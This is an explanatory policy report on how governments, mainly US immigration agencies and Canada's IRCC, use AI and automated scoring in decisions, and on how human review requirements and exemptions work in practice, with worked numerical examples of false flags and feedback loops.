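# Government use of AI in immigration, war and financial supervision, and the loss of human judgement in state decisions

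## How a machine's output becomes a government decision

Governments now use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to deport, what to strike in war and which financial firms to investigate. Immigration authorities use software to sort visa and asylum files or pick out people for enforcement, and armed forces use it to generate proposed targets. Financial supervisors, the public bodies that oversee banks, insurers and markets, use software known as suptech (short for supervisory technology) to search firms' data for signs of wrongdoing. Nearly every government that does this says a human being stays in charge. That person's actual role varies a great deal, and most of the dispute about these systems is about that role.

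An *automated decision system* is software that makes a decision about a person or a thing, or produces a score, flag or recommendation that somebody uses to make one. The second kind matters more, because an official is nearly always involved after the software has run. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 41 US federal agencies reported AI uses for the 2025 government inventory, up from 21 in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, listed 86 uses that support law enforcement, 36% of its total. These figures do not measure how much any one tool decides.

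Immigration control, war and financial supervision involve very different daily work, but each gives the state a power that few others can match: to remove a person from the country, to use force, or to discipline the people who hold everyone else's money. A supervisor can fine a bank or put it out of business by taking away its licence. Deportations and air strikes are even harder to undo. It therefore matters who makes these decisions and whether that person had a reason.

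### Work that only officials may do

The US government buys a great deal of work from private companies, and it has long needed a rule about which work it may not buy. An *inherently governmental function* is one that is, in the words of a federal statute, "so intimately related to the public interest" that a federal employee must perform it. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), better known as Policy Letter 11-01, explains how agencies should apply this definition. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the purchasing arm of the White House budget office, issued it.

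The letter sets two tests, and officials must perform any function that meets either one. The first is whether the work by its nature exercises sovereign power, as arresting a person or sentencing someone to prison does, however little choice the official has. The second is whether the work involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action where others were open, unless existing rules already confine the acceptable choices and an official oversees the result. The definition also covers work that significantly affects "the life, liberty, or property of private persons".

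Parts of all three fields fall under this. The letter's examples include combat, the command of military forces, adjudication, and the approval of licensing actions and inspections. It does not name deportation, but removing someone would almost certainly affect their liberty. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) keeps the flat ban on using contracts for such functions, with a slightly different list that includes the command of military forces but not combat.

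None of this was written with software in mind. The letter distinguishes federal employees from contractors, so under its terms an agency whose own staff operate a scoring program has not outsourced anything. The definition also normally excludes gathering information and giving recommendations, which is how agencies tend to describe what their AI does. The letter is guidance about contracting and gives no one a right they can enforce in court.

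Still, the office had thought carefully about how an adviser can end up deciding. Under the letter, a contractor may recommend, but its work must not be so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it pre-empts the official's decision. An official's approval cannot be a "rubber stamp" from someone who depends completely on the contractor's knowledge and cannot judge the draft or consider alternatives. Agencies should also consider whether lack of time will restrict the official's power to refuse. With "model" in place of "contractor", these are very good tests for AI, probably better than most written for the purpose. The FAR Council's proposed rewrite in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) would require special oversight of contracts for recommendations and analyses that can influence government decisions. The proposed text on inherently governmental functions still does not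 mention AI.

Some US agencies say AI may help prepare their decisions but not make them. A Special Operations Command notice, quoted in the law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, allows AI to summarise companies' bids and highlight their strengths and weaknesses, but promises that the command "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool". The Environmental Protection Agency intends to have AI draft enforcement actions but treats the final determination as "inherently a government function", according to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making*. Whether these limits are enough depends on how much the AI's earlier work leaves for officials to decide.

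### The stages of a decision

A government decision has seven stages. Someone gathers data, selects the cases that deserve attention, scores them and recommends what to do. An official then signs to approve the decision, someone acts on it, and the person affected may appeal. Software can do the work at any of these stages.

A case from outside the three fields shows this process clearly, because a lawsuit made the paperwork public. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants already awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful and described how they happened (McMahon, 2026). Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting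 unit, ran the cancellations.

The two worked from short project descriptions in a spreadsheet and did not open the applications. They selected grants from the Biden years, using ratings by the agency's own staff of how far each one touched on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and keyword searches for terms such as "tribal" and "equality". For grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI, one of the two, Justin Fox, then put each description into ChatGPT and asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit into 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry tried to get city governments to change their building codes.

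Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into lists of recommendations, which went to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, for approval. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had been used. McDonald objected to some of the cancellations but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and the two DOGE men overruled him. Fox then sent the notices from an account outside the agency over McDonald's name, though McDonald had not typed the signature himself. About 40 Biden-era grants survived. The grantees challenged the cancellations in a lawsuit, and the final ruling came a year after they filed it.

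Two people who wanted to cancel grants chose ChatGPT and wrote the question it answered, so it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT cancelled the grants. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted the chatbot's outputs wholesale as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations. That goes further than McMahon's ruling, which describes final lists that combined those outputs with the staff ratings. But a one-line answer from the chatbot could put a grant on the list even if the agency's staff had cleared it, and the men who made the final decision never went back to the application. The termination letter went out under the name of someone who had argued against part of it.

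This process was crude, and a careful agency would do better at every stage, but it would still face a problem at selection. For example, Policy Letter 11-01, from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, reserves the choice of new federal employees for officials but lets contractors screen résumés under agency guidelines. When a contractor screens out an applicant, that is effectively the final decision, because no official ever considers the applicant. The applicant also receives no refusal with reasons to appeal against.

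### In, on and out of the loop

People who design or regulate these systems usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts without anyone approving or watching at the time. A *decision support* system informs or recommends while an official formally decides, so it has a human in the loop by definition.

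These terms describe approval and action, but not the steps before them. The humanities grants, for example, had a human in the loop on paper. The terms also make it easy to give a whole system one label when it may need two. *Triage* means sorting cases into groups that then get different amounts or kinds of human attention. A triage tool can put a person in the loop for one group of files while no one ever opens the other.

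A person who reviews a machine's output may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow the output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments can measure how strong this tendency is among officials. People often use the term more broadly, but this definition requires that the reviewer has other evidence. A reviewer who sees a score but no case file, or who has only ninety seconds per case, has nothing else to go on. Training might reduce the bias, but it will not help a reviewer who lacks the file or the time to read it.

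### A worked example

Suppose an immigration agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent. (All the numbers here are invented.) It buys a tool that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applications.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 9,470 files, so its maker can truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 95%, although a tool that never flagged anyone would score 98%. Yet 490 of the 650 flags, about 75%, are wrong. Honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudulent ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applications were fraudulent, the same tool would produce 1,600 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, and only 20%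 of its flags would be wrong. Judging how far to trust a flag therefore requires knowing how common fraud is, as well as the tool's error rates.

If a human reviewer then checks all 650 flags and overturns 30% of the wrong ones, the review clears 147 honest applicants and leaves 343 with a finding of fraud against them. Even if the reviewer also upholds all 160 correct flags, 343 of the agency's 503 confirmed fraud findings are against honest people. Review has reduced the share of wrong results from 75% to 68%, and each finding now carries an official's name.

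Nobody reviews the 9,350 files that the tool did not flag. They include 40 frauds, but the agency will not learn that any exist unless it reads a random sample of these files. Reading all of them at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,100 hours, and the agency bought the tool to avoid that work.

Time limits the reviewer too. At 20 minutes a file, one person needs about 217 hours, or five and a half working weeks, to review the 650 flags. At 5 minutes a file, the work takes 54 hours. A manager who sets the pace at 5 minutes changes what the reviewer can find, but the agency can still describe the system as decision support with a human in the loop.

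### What to ask of any such system

It is therefore better to judge a system by what the machine decides than by its label. In the example, the machine decides 9,350 cases outright, because nobody looks at them again, and it chooses which 650 people fall under suspicion. The agency would probably say only that an officer makes the final decision.

Human judgement also depends on what the person can see and change. McDonald could see the one-line rationales and thought some of them made no sense, but he could not get his objections acted on. The reviewer in the example, by contrast, has full power to overturn a flag but perhaps five minutes to find grounds for doing so.

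Someone must also give reasons for the decision, and it must be clear who. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that US administrative law assumes a human decision-maker who deliberates and can explain the decision in the record. In the grants case, the government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's classifications, but the court held that they were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted by Ascher).

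The last question is who can find out that AI was used. The notices sent to the grantees cited the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but did not mention a chatbot. When the grantees sued, the government produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered it to look again, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which included references to ChatGPT.

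## United States: choosing whom to investigate, detain and deport

Three agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) do most of the US government's immigration work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the borders, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for benefits such as asylum and citizenship. All three use AI, and DHS must publish an annual inventory of those uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 entries in the January 2026 inventory. ICE had 51 of them, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

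### Finding people

ICE uses ImmigrationOS, a platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir, to choose and track its targets. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes a system that combines government records with commercial data and helps ICE decide whom to pursue first. ICE's existing Palantir case system already connects student visa monitoring, GPS tracking and travel histories, according to Biometric Update. Procurement filings discussed in its article *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* show that ICE wants to see people's status or movements in near real time and to have help prioritising enforcement. The filings contain little detail about how the software would set priorities. It might give officers a ranked list of people or just a very good search engine, and a ranked list would leave them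 much less to decide.

More is public about ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), another Palantir tool, which ICE began using in June 2025. DHS's official inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a modest use of AI, in which large language models extract addresses from messy records such as rap sheets and warrants and put them into a standard format. According to the entry, ICE officers review the resulting leads, decide which ones they can act on, and share those with other offices.

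The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide for ELITE. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets and gives officers a dossier on each one, including a "confidence score" for the person's address. It draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government sources. Agents can use the map to choose which neighbourhoods to raid, based on the density of potential targets.

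The confidence score rates the address, not the person. It depends on how recent and accurate the information is likely to be, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), and ICE pays private investigators to verify the data. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the map shows 40 targets within a few blocks, each with a 70% chance of living at the listed address. Agents can expect to find about 28 of them there, which may well justify the trip, but they will also go to about 12 homes where the target does not live. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* objects that this approach puts sending agents to a neighbourhood ahead of being certain of an address, and asks whether a probability can support a lawful arrest.

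Private companies do much of the searching. ICE has hired 13 of them for "skip tracing", which means finding people who have moved or dropped out of sight. Mackler reports that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a combined maximum of 650,000. Policy Letter 11-01 normally lets contractors gather information, so the arrangement does not obviously break the rule on work reserved for officials, even though the contractors' findings determine where the officials go.

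### Reading asylum claims and social media

USCIS built Asylum Text Analytics to catch copied stories. The software scans the written narratives in applications for asylum and for withholding of removal, a related protection against deportation, and looks for language patterns that several applications share (DHS, quoted in Browning, 2025, *The Automation of Deportation*). Flagged applications get extra scrutiny. According to Mackler, the tool also monitors the network of lawyers and others who prepare applications.

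Shared wording can mean that someone sold the same invented story to many clients, or that one lawyer or translator helped many people who fled the same events. Browning thinks such a system is especially likely to discriminate against applicants with limited English, and they probably rely most on other people's phrasing. An applicant could often explain the shared wording in a sentence, but only if the officer asked about it. USCIS does not tell applicants about the flag, and its training materials, which Mackler cites from a lawsuit over public records, require officers to get special authorisation before raising an AI-derived finding in an interview.

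It is unclear whether USCIS still uses the tool. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, writes that DHS shut it down by the end of 2024, but Mackler, writing in August 2026, describes it in the present tense. Shah also found that DHS called some uses "retired" when it had only removed them from the inventory after deciding they were not AI. The advocacy group Refugees International requested records on the tool in December 2022 and sued for them two years later (Refugees International, *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*).

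The State Department, which issues visas, runs "Catch and Revoke". In March 2025, sources in the department confirmed that it would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to Browning. The aim was to find foreign nationals who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and cancel their visas. The tool takes in posts and presumably returns a flag or a summary to an official, who decides whether to revoke the visa. How long officials spend on each account, and how often they disagree with the tool, is unknown. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued after the State Department failed to produce any of the records the group had requested.

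Mackler describes the arrest that month of Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University student and pro-Palestinian activist, as an early test of the programme. But Khalil was already well known, and Mackler offers no evidence that software picked him out.

*The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) describes an earlier ICE plan for a similar system, which would have used machine learning to judge whether visa applicants and holders were likely to contribute to society or threaten it. ICE dropped the plan in 2018 because it could not find a good enough ready-made product, and paid for 180 human analysts instead. Earlier DHS pilots had struggled even to match social media accounts to the right people. Mackler reports that ICE has now bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day, for an operation of about 30 contractors. So few people cannot read that many posts,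 so they will see only those the software selects.

### The Hurricane Score and its feedback loop

ICE releases some of the people it wants to deport and monitors them while their cases continue. Its Intensive Supervision Appearance Program had 181,715 participants in October 2024, according to ICE. Some check in through a phone app and others wear GPS ankle monitors. Officers review each case periodically and may tighten or loosen the monitoring. ICE built the Hurricane Score in-house to help with these reviews and deployed it in February 2019.

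An officer or analyst entered what ICE already knew about the participant, and the model returned a number from 1 to 5. A higher number meant a higher estimated risk that the person would abscond, or drop out of contact. DHS's inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, explains that ICE trained the model on closed cases to find patterns associated with absconding. Fortune (2024) reported a letter in which Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, said the inputs included the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. Shah and Browning both write that ICE used the score to decide whom to release from detention, but DHS's own descriptions cover only people it had already released.

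Mackler criticizes the design because one input was the level of monitoring a person had already received, and closer monitoring made a high-risk score more likely. Suppose an officer, out of caution, moves a woman from the phone app to an ankle monitor, and her behaviour does not change afterwards. At her next review, the model takes the ankle monitor into account and returns a 4 instead of a 3. The higher score gives the officer a reason to keep the monitor on and perhaps to require more frequent check-ins, and the model then includes those stricter conditions in its next score.

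A model could learn such a pattern from the closed cases, in which officers had presumably put the people they considered risky under the closest supervision. If those people absconded more often than others, the model would link close supervision with absconding, even if the supervision had prevented some of it. The next officer then sees a score that reflects an earlier officer's hunch but looks like a statistical finding. An officer who treats the existing ankle monitor and the high score as separate warnings is counting the same evidence twice.

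Violations could also feed the loop. If three people each miss 2% of their check-ins, the one who reports monthly will miss about one every four years, the one who reports weekly about one a year, and the one who reports daily about seven a year. If the model counted violations without adjusting for how many chances each person had to commit one, it would rate the daily reporter as by far the riskiest. Hysen's description includes no such adjustment.

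Officers had the rest of the file and could disagree with the score, but they could correct for this loop only if they knew that the monitoring level was one of the inputs and how it affected the score. Mackler gives no figures for how many people ended up under closer monitoring this way, so any harm from this known design flaw remains unmeasured.

Hysen (2024) admits in *AI at DHS* that a review that year, more than five years after ICE began using the score, found that the model had not been tested enough for bias. His staff and ICE then compared scores with absconding and found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. The test is useful, but it cannot detect the loop, because a model that overstates the risk for everyone on an ankle monitor, whatever their nationality, would still pass.

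The model also had to predict absconding, which was fairly rare. The department's inspector general reported that, by ICE's own measures, few participants absconded (DHS OIG, 2015). As in the fraud example, many of the high scores could therefore belong to people who would have complied. The true rate is also uncertain, because the GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found that ICE leaves some relevant participants out when it calculates how many abscond.

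ICE retired the score by July 2026 and gave no public reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, guessed in FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. The score may have mattered little by then. In June 2025 ICE had encouraged officers to move more people onto ankle monitors, and in about a year the number wearing them rose from about 17,000 to nearly 54,000, while total enrolment in the monitoring programme stayed at roughly 184,000. *U.S. Immigration & Customs Enforcement (ICE) Expands Ankle Monitor Program* (tuzarapost, 2026) reports these figures from the company that runs the programme. A class action filed in June 2026 alleges that ICE moved people onto ankle monitors without assessing them individually. ICE has said that officers decide each case on its own facts. The company earns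 more from ankle monitors than from the phone app, and *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) identifies it as the largest private operator of ICE detention centres.

### How the detention tool stopped recommending release

ICE changed what happened to people by writing to its officers about ankle monitors, much as it had done in 2017 by editing software.

After an arrest, an ICE officer decides whether to detain or release the person, and a supervisor reviews and approves the decision. Since 2012 officers have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) for this. It takes in the person's criminal history, community ties and special vulnerabilities, rates the danger to the public and the risk of flight, and originally could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release option. It also cut referrals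 to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after that date. The people ICE arrested in the two periods were presumably much alike, so a sudden change in outcomes suggests that the software caused it. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in cases where it would once have recommended something else, yet officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

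Before the change, Hausman found, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but virtually never rejected a recommendation to detain, so automation bias alone does not explain the effect. Judges who use similar tools in criminal bail cases do reject recommendations to detain, and in one study they rejected more than half. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may lack the independence to do the same because they answer to their supervisors. An officer who releases someone against the tool's recommendation will probably also be blamed if that person disappears. Hausman could not tell from the data whether the effect differed by nationality or race, or how much of it came from changes to the risk scores and how much from the missing recommendation.

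Two officials reviewed the software's result for each detained person, but the change still halved releases. Belsher told The Intercept (2020), in an interview about a lawsuit over the tool, that detained people had no lawyer and could not submit evidence at this stage. ICE did not show them the tool's result, and they could not challenge it within the agency.

Yet DHS does not count the RCA as AI. Hysen concluded that it only automates rules that people wrote, and the government's definition of AI excludes such systems. The best evidence that software changes detention decisions in the United States therefore concerns a tool that the federal rules on AI do not cover.

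### The federal rule on high-impact AI

Those rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Known as M-25-21, it replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, and kept much of its structure. AI counts as *high-impact* when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, location tracking and social media monitoring, and risk assessments of foreign nationals in connection with immigration, asylum or detention.

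Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment, reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. It must then monitor the system for harm, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Affected people must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

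Nothing in this list requires an agency to tell people that it used AI on them. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that M-24-10 required agencies to notify a person when AI contributed to an adverse decision, but that DHS had set up no process for doing so. A right of appeal is of little use to people who don't know that AI was used. The condition "when appropriate" is also weak. DHS, for example, classed the Hurricane Score as high-impact but declared that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out any appeal.

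An agency can also avoid the practices. Its chief AI officer may waive any of them in writing if the officer finds that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them. The agency can also determine that a use in a presumed category is not high-impact because its output is not a principal basis for any decision or action. This determination removes all seven practices and, unlike a waiver, needs no yearly renewal.

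The agency therefore makes each of these decisions about itself, though it must publish a summary of its determinations and waivers. Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a breach cannot claim rights under it in court. Policy Letter 11-01 has the same weakness.

### Human review as a reason for exemption

DHS hardly needs waivers, because it can exempt AI uses by determining that they fall outside the rule's definition. Hysen granted no waivers in December 2024, but he determined that 27 uses in presumed categories did not meet the definition then in force and that 39 did. Of the active uses in the January 2026 inventory, 51 were high-impact and 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department thus exempted 41% of the uses in question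 under Biden's rule and 47% under Trump's. For most of the exempted uses, it argued that the AI plays a supporting role and is not the principal basis for what officials do.

CBP's surveillance towers along the border use sensors to detect movement, and AI classifies each detected object as a person or something of a similar shape. Agents then review every image alert and decide whether to act. Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. He said he would change his mind if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out with no human review. He still told CBP to follow the minimum practices because of the public interest in the towers.

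DHS makes a similar argument for ELITE. In the inventory, it writes that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers review and validate them, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation that includes checking where the AI's output came from.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a fallacy, arguing that people cannot review an output and then act as though they had never seen it, and that the system has already filtered what they see. Border agents cannot watch the whole border, so they go where the alerts are. Just Security had objected to earlier exemptions on related grounds, arguing that material a human has reviewed may still be used in an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated outputs. Froude goes too far in writing that DHS has declined to classify its AI-driven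 immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since Nextgov counted 35 high-impact uses among the 86 in law enforcement.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "basis". The basis of a decision can mean the evidence that justifies it. In that sense, an agent who sees a picture of a person crossing the desert acts on the basis of the picture, not the alert that brought it up. But the basis can also mean whatever led an official to make a decision about this person at all. In that sense the alert is plainly a basis, since no agent would have looked without it. M-25-21 doesn't specify which meaning applies. Vought's statement that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" supports the critics, as does the definition, which asks for *a* principal basis, not the only one. A footnote supports DHS, because it allows AI to be part of the process in a presumed category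 without being a principal basis.

DHS has the better argument on the towers, because the agent can see whether the alert is right, which most reviewers of AI outputs cannot do. Its argument is harder to accept for ELITE, because an officer cannot tell from an address on a screen whether it is correct, and has to check the source document or send someone to the house. DHS says that officers validate the data but does not say how often they reject a lead, which would be the obvious evidence. ICE could have made the same claim about the RCA in the year the tool stopped recommending release, since an officer and a supervisor reviewed its recommendations.

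The ELITE exemption also depends on how much of the tool counts as AI. M-25-21 covers only the functions of an information system that use or rely on AI. If language models extract the addresses and ordinary software draws the map, DHS can truthfully tell OMB that its AI produces addresses, even if an officer uses the whole tool to choose a neighbourhood. The descriptions of ELITE by 404 Media and in the inventory may therefore both be accurate.

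Some of ICE's contract terms are looser still. A $12.2 million contract for an AI system to find and profile targets requires human oversight and bars AI from being the "sole basis" for enforcement actions, according to Latin Times' *ICE Approves $12 Million Contract for AI System*. Almost any human involvement would satisfy the "sole basis" rule.

### What outsiders can check

Since DHS decides how to classify its own systems, outsiders depend on the inventory being complete and accurate. The department's inspector general found the inventory incomplete in early 2025. DHS had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, Nextgov reports. According to Mackler, the inspector general also found that DHS had not done enough to show that its systems complied with the rules, for instance by documenting how it tested them for effects on privacy and civil rights.

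The lawsuit that produced the USCIS training materials, *Pangea Legal Services et al v USCIS et al (DHS AI FOIA)*, also brought out internal lists of ICE's AI tools. Three immigrants' rights groups, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, filed it in October 2024. Mackler reports that the records show ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. Some of the 19-tool gap probably comes from how the tools were counted. Immigration Impact gives 23 as the number of *deployed* ICE uses in the 2024 inventory, and DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 27 for ICE in January 2025. DHS also merges similar uses into one entry and leaves out national security systems and certain commercial products. Mao and colleagues had already called the inventory incomplete in June 2024.

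The 3 April deadline was the first real test of M-25-21. In January 2026 ICE agents were already using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints against government records, and DHS classed it as high-impact. But ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plan, and had no fail-safe or appeal process. Hendrix notes that 404 Media had documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice. The safeguards may have been in place by April, but DHS did not post an inventory with updated safeguards until July. For three months, nobody outside the department could tell whether it had met the deadline or should have switched systems off.

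The July update did not make this much easier. FedScoop found that ICE had moved its licence plate reader, which it had put into operation in September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted all the information about its safeguards. Pilot status can exempt a tool from the minimum practices. CBP removed the high-impact classification from an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the risk information it had previously filled in. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact.

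Several unions are suing federal immigration agencies over the use of AI to monitor what noncitizens say online, and a federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss the case, as Clough (2026) reported on 2 October. The agencies had relied on restrictions in US immigration law on lawsuits that challenge a person's deportation, but the judge found that these did not bar the suit because the unions are not contesting any individual's deportation. The ruling does not decide whether the monitoring is lawful.

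## Canada: visa software that may approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), decides applications for visas, study and work permits, and permanent residence. It lets software approve parts of some applications and a few applications in full, but only an officer may refuse an application. The US rules on high-impact AI contain no comparable rule.

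The department uses two very different kinds of tool, which people often confuse in public debate. Its *advanced analytics* models sort incoming applications by rules, some of which come from machine learning. Chinook is a spreadsheet-based program that shows an officer many files at once and helps write refusal notes.

### How the models sort applications

Visitors to Canada must be eligible, which largely means convincing an officer that they will leave at the end of their stay. They must also be admissible, which means passing security and criminal checks. The visitor visa models deal only with eligibility. IRCC began using them in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its 2026 briefing note for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

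Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* draws on released government documents to explain how IRCC built the China model. The department's Beijing office wrote a first set of rules from statistics, industry trends and past cases. Software then tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to find those that had reliably coincided with approval or refusal. This produced a *decision tree*, a series of either-or questions that leads each application to one end point. In a hypothetical branch, the first question might be whether the applicant has visited Canada before, and the second whether they have a job. If nearly all past applicants at an end point got visas, the model can treat new applicants who reach it as routine.

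IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that staff review these rules before using them and that the system cannot add rules by itself. The model approves the eligibility of routine applicants and sends everyone else to an officer for a full review. An officer still checks whether the routine applicants are admissible, makes the final decision and can overturn the model's approval. IRCC's 2022 brief to a parliamentary committee, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, reported that the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster. IRCC also sends a share of the model's approvals to officers for full review, which is a good way to find out whether the model approves too many applicants.

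IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two systems that can make the final decision to approve an application without an officer. One handles electronic travel authorizations, which most visitors from visa-exempt countries need before they fly, and the other handled emergency travel applications from Ukraine. Both rely only on rules that officers wrote. According to its February 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, IRCC has used automation with machine-learned rules to assess more than 7 million applications across all its programmes.

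### What Chinook does

Chinook copies applicants' details from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can view several applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. Officers can also set "risk indicators" and word flags to pick out applications of concern. According to an IRCC affidavit that Meurrens Law describes, officers see a message that the spreadsheet does not replace reviewing the documents. The program includes a refusal notes generator, and the message includes an instruction to write an individual note if the generated text does not reflect the officer's reasons.

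IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, and nothing in the court cases about it shows otherwise. The rule against AI refusals therefore does not apply to Chinook, even though it is the tool that helps officers refuse applications. Its generator makes a standard refusal quicker to write than an individual one, which matters a great deal to an officer with many files.

### What an applicant loses outside the fast group

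People whom the model does not clear wait longer, and officers fully review the eligibility of all of them but only a sample of those it clears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have equally good applications and that officers would mistakenly refuse 10% of them. Without the model, officers refuse 100 people. If the model clears 600 and officers never overturn it, they review the other 400 and refuse 40. The model has refused nobody and has prevented 60 mistaken refusals, but the remaining 40 all fall on people it did not clear.

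An approve-only model can therefore treat people unequally even if it makes nobody worse off. That would be hard to defend if the people it did not approve came mostly from certain countries, or if it had passed them over because of earlier mistakes by officers. IRCC says, for example, that approval to visit Canada within the past ten years can make a file routine, so someone whom an officer wrongly refused five years ago may lack that advantage today.

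The model also learns from officers' past decisions, and their record is poor in some areas. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% for French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding concerns study permits, so it does not show that the visitor visa model is biased. IRCC says it reviews its rules for discriminatory effects, but it keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, and no comparable independent review has examined the triage system.

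The example also assumes that officers judge the remaining 400 files as they would have without the model. If they expect these files to be weaker and refuse 30% of them, refusals total 120, compared with 100 without the software. The approve-only rule protects applicants only if officers draw no conclusion from the model's failure to approve a file.

### Whether the officer can tell

According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), IRCC states in its published assessment of the visitor visa model that officers will not know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. This keeps officers from seeing why the model sorted a file as it did, but they can probably still tell when it did not approve one. Officers only have to check admissibility when eligibility is already approved, so an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the model did not approve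 it.

IRCC seems to accept that officers can tell when a tool has not approved an application automatically. Its 2026 briefing note says it trains officers not to refuse an application just because of this, and that training would be unnecessary if they could not tell. It is less clear whether they can distinguish a medium-risk file from a high-risk one. Meurrens Law found that in a 2021 pilot for spousal applications, the model produced reports for officers to use when deciding eligibility, and IRCC deleted the reports after use.

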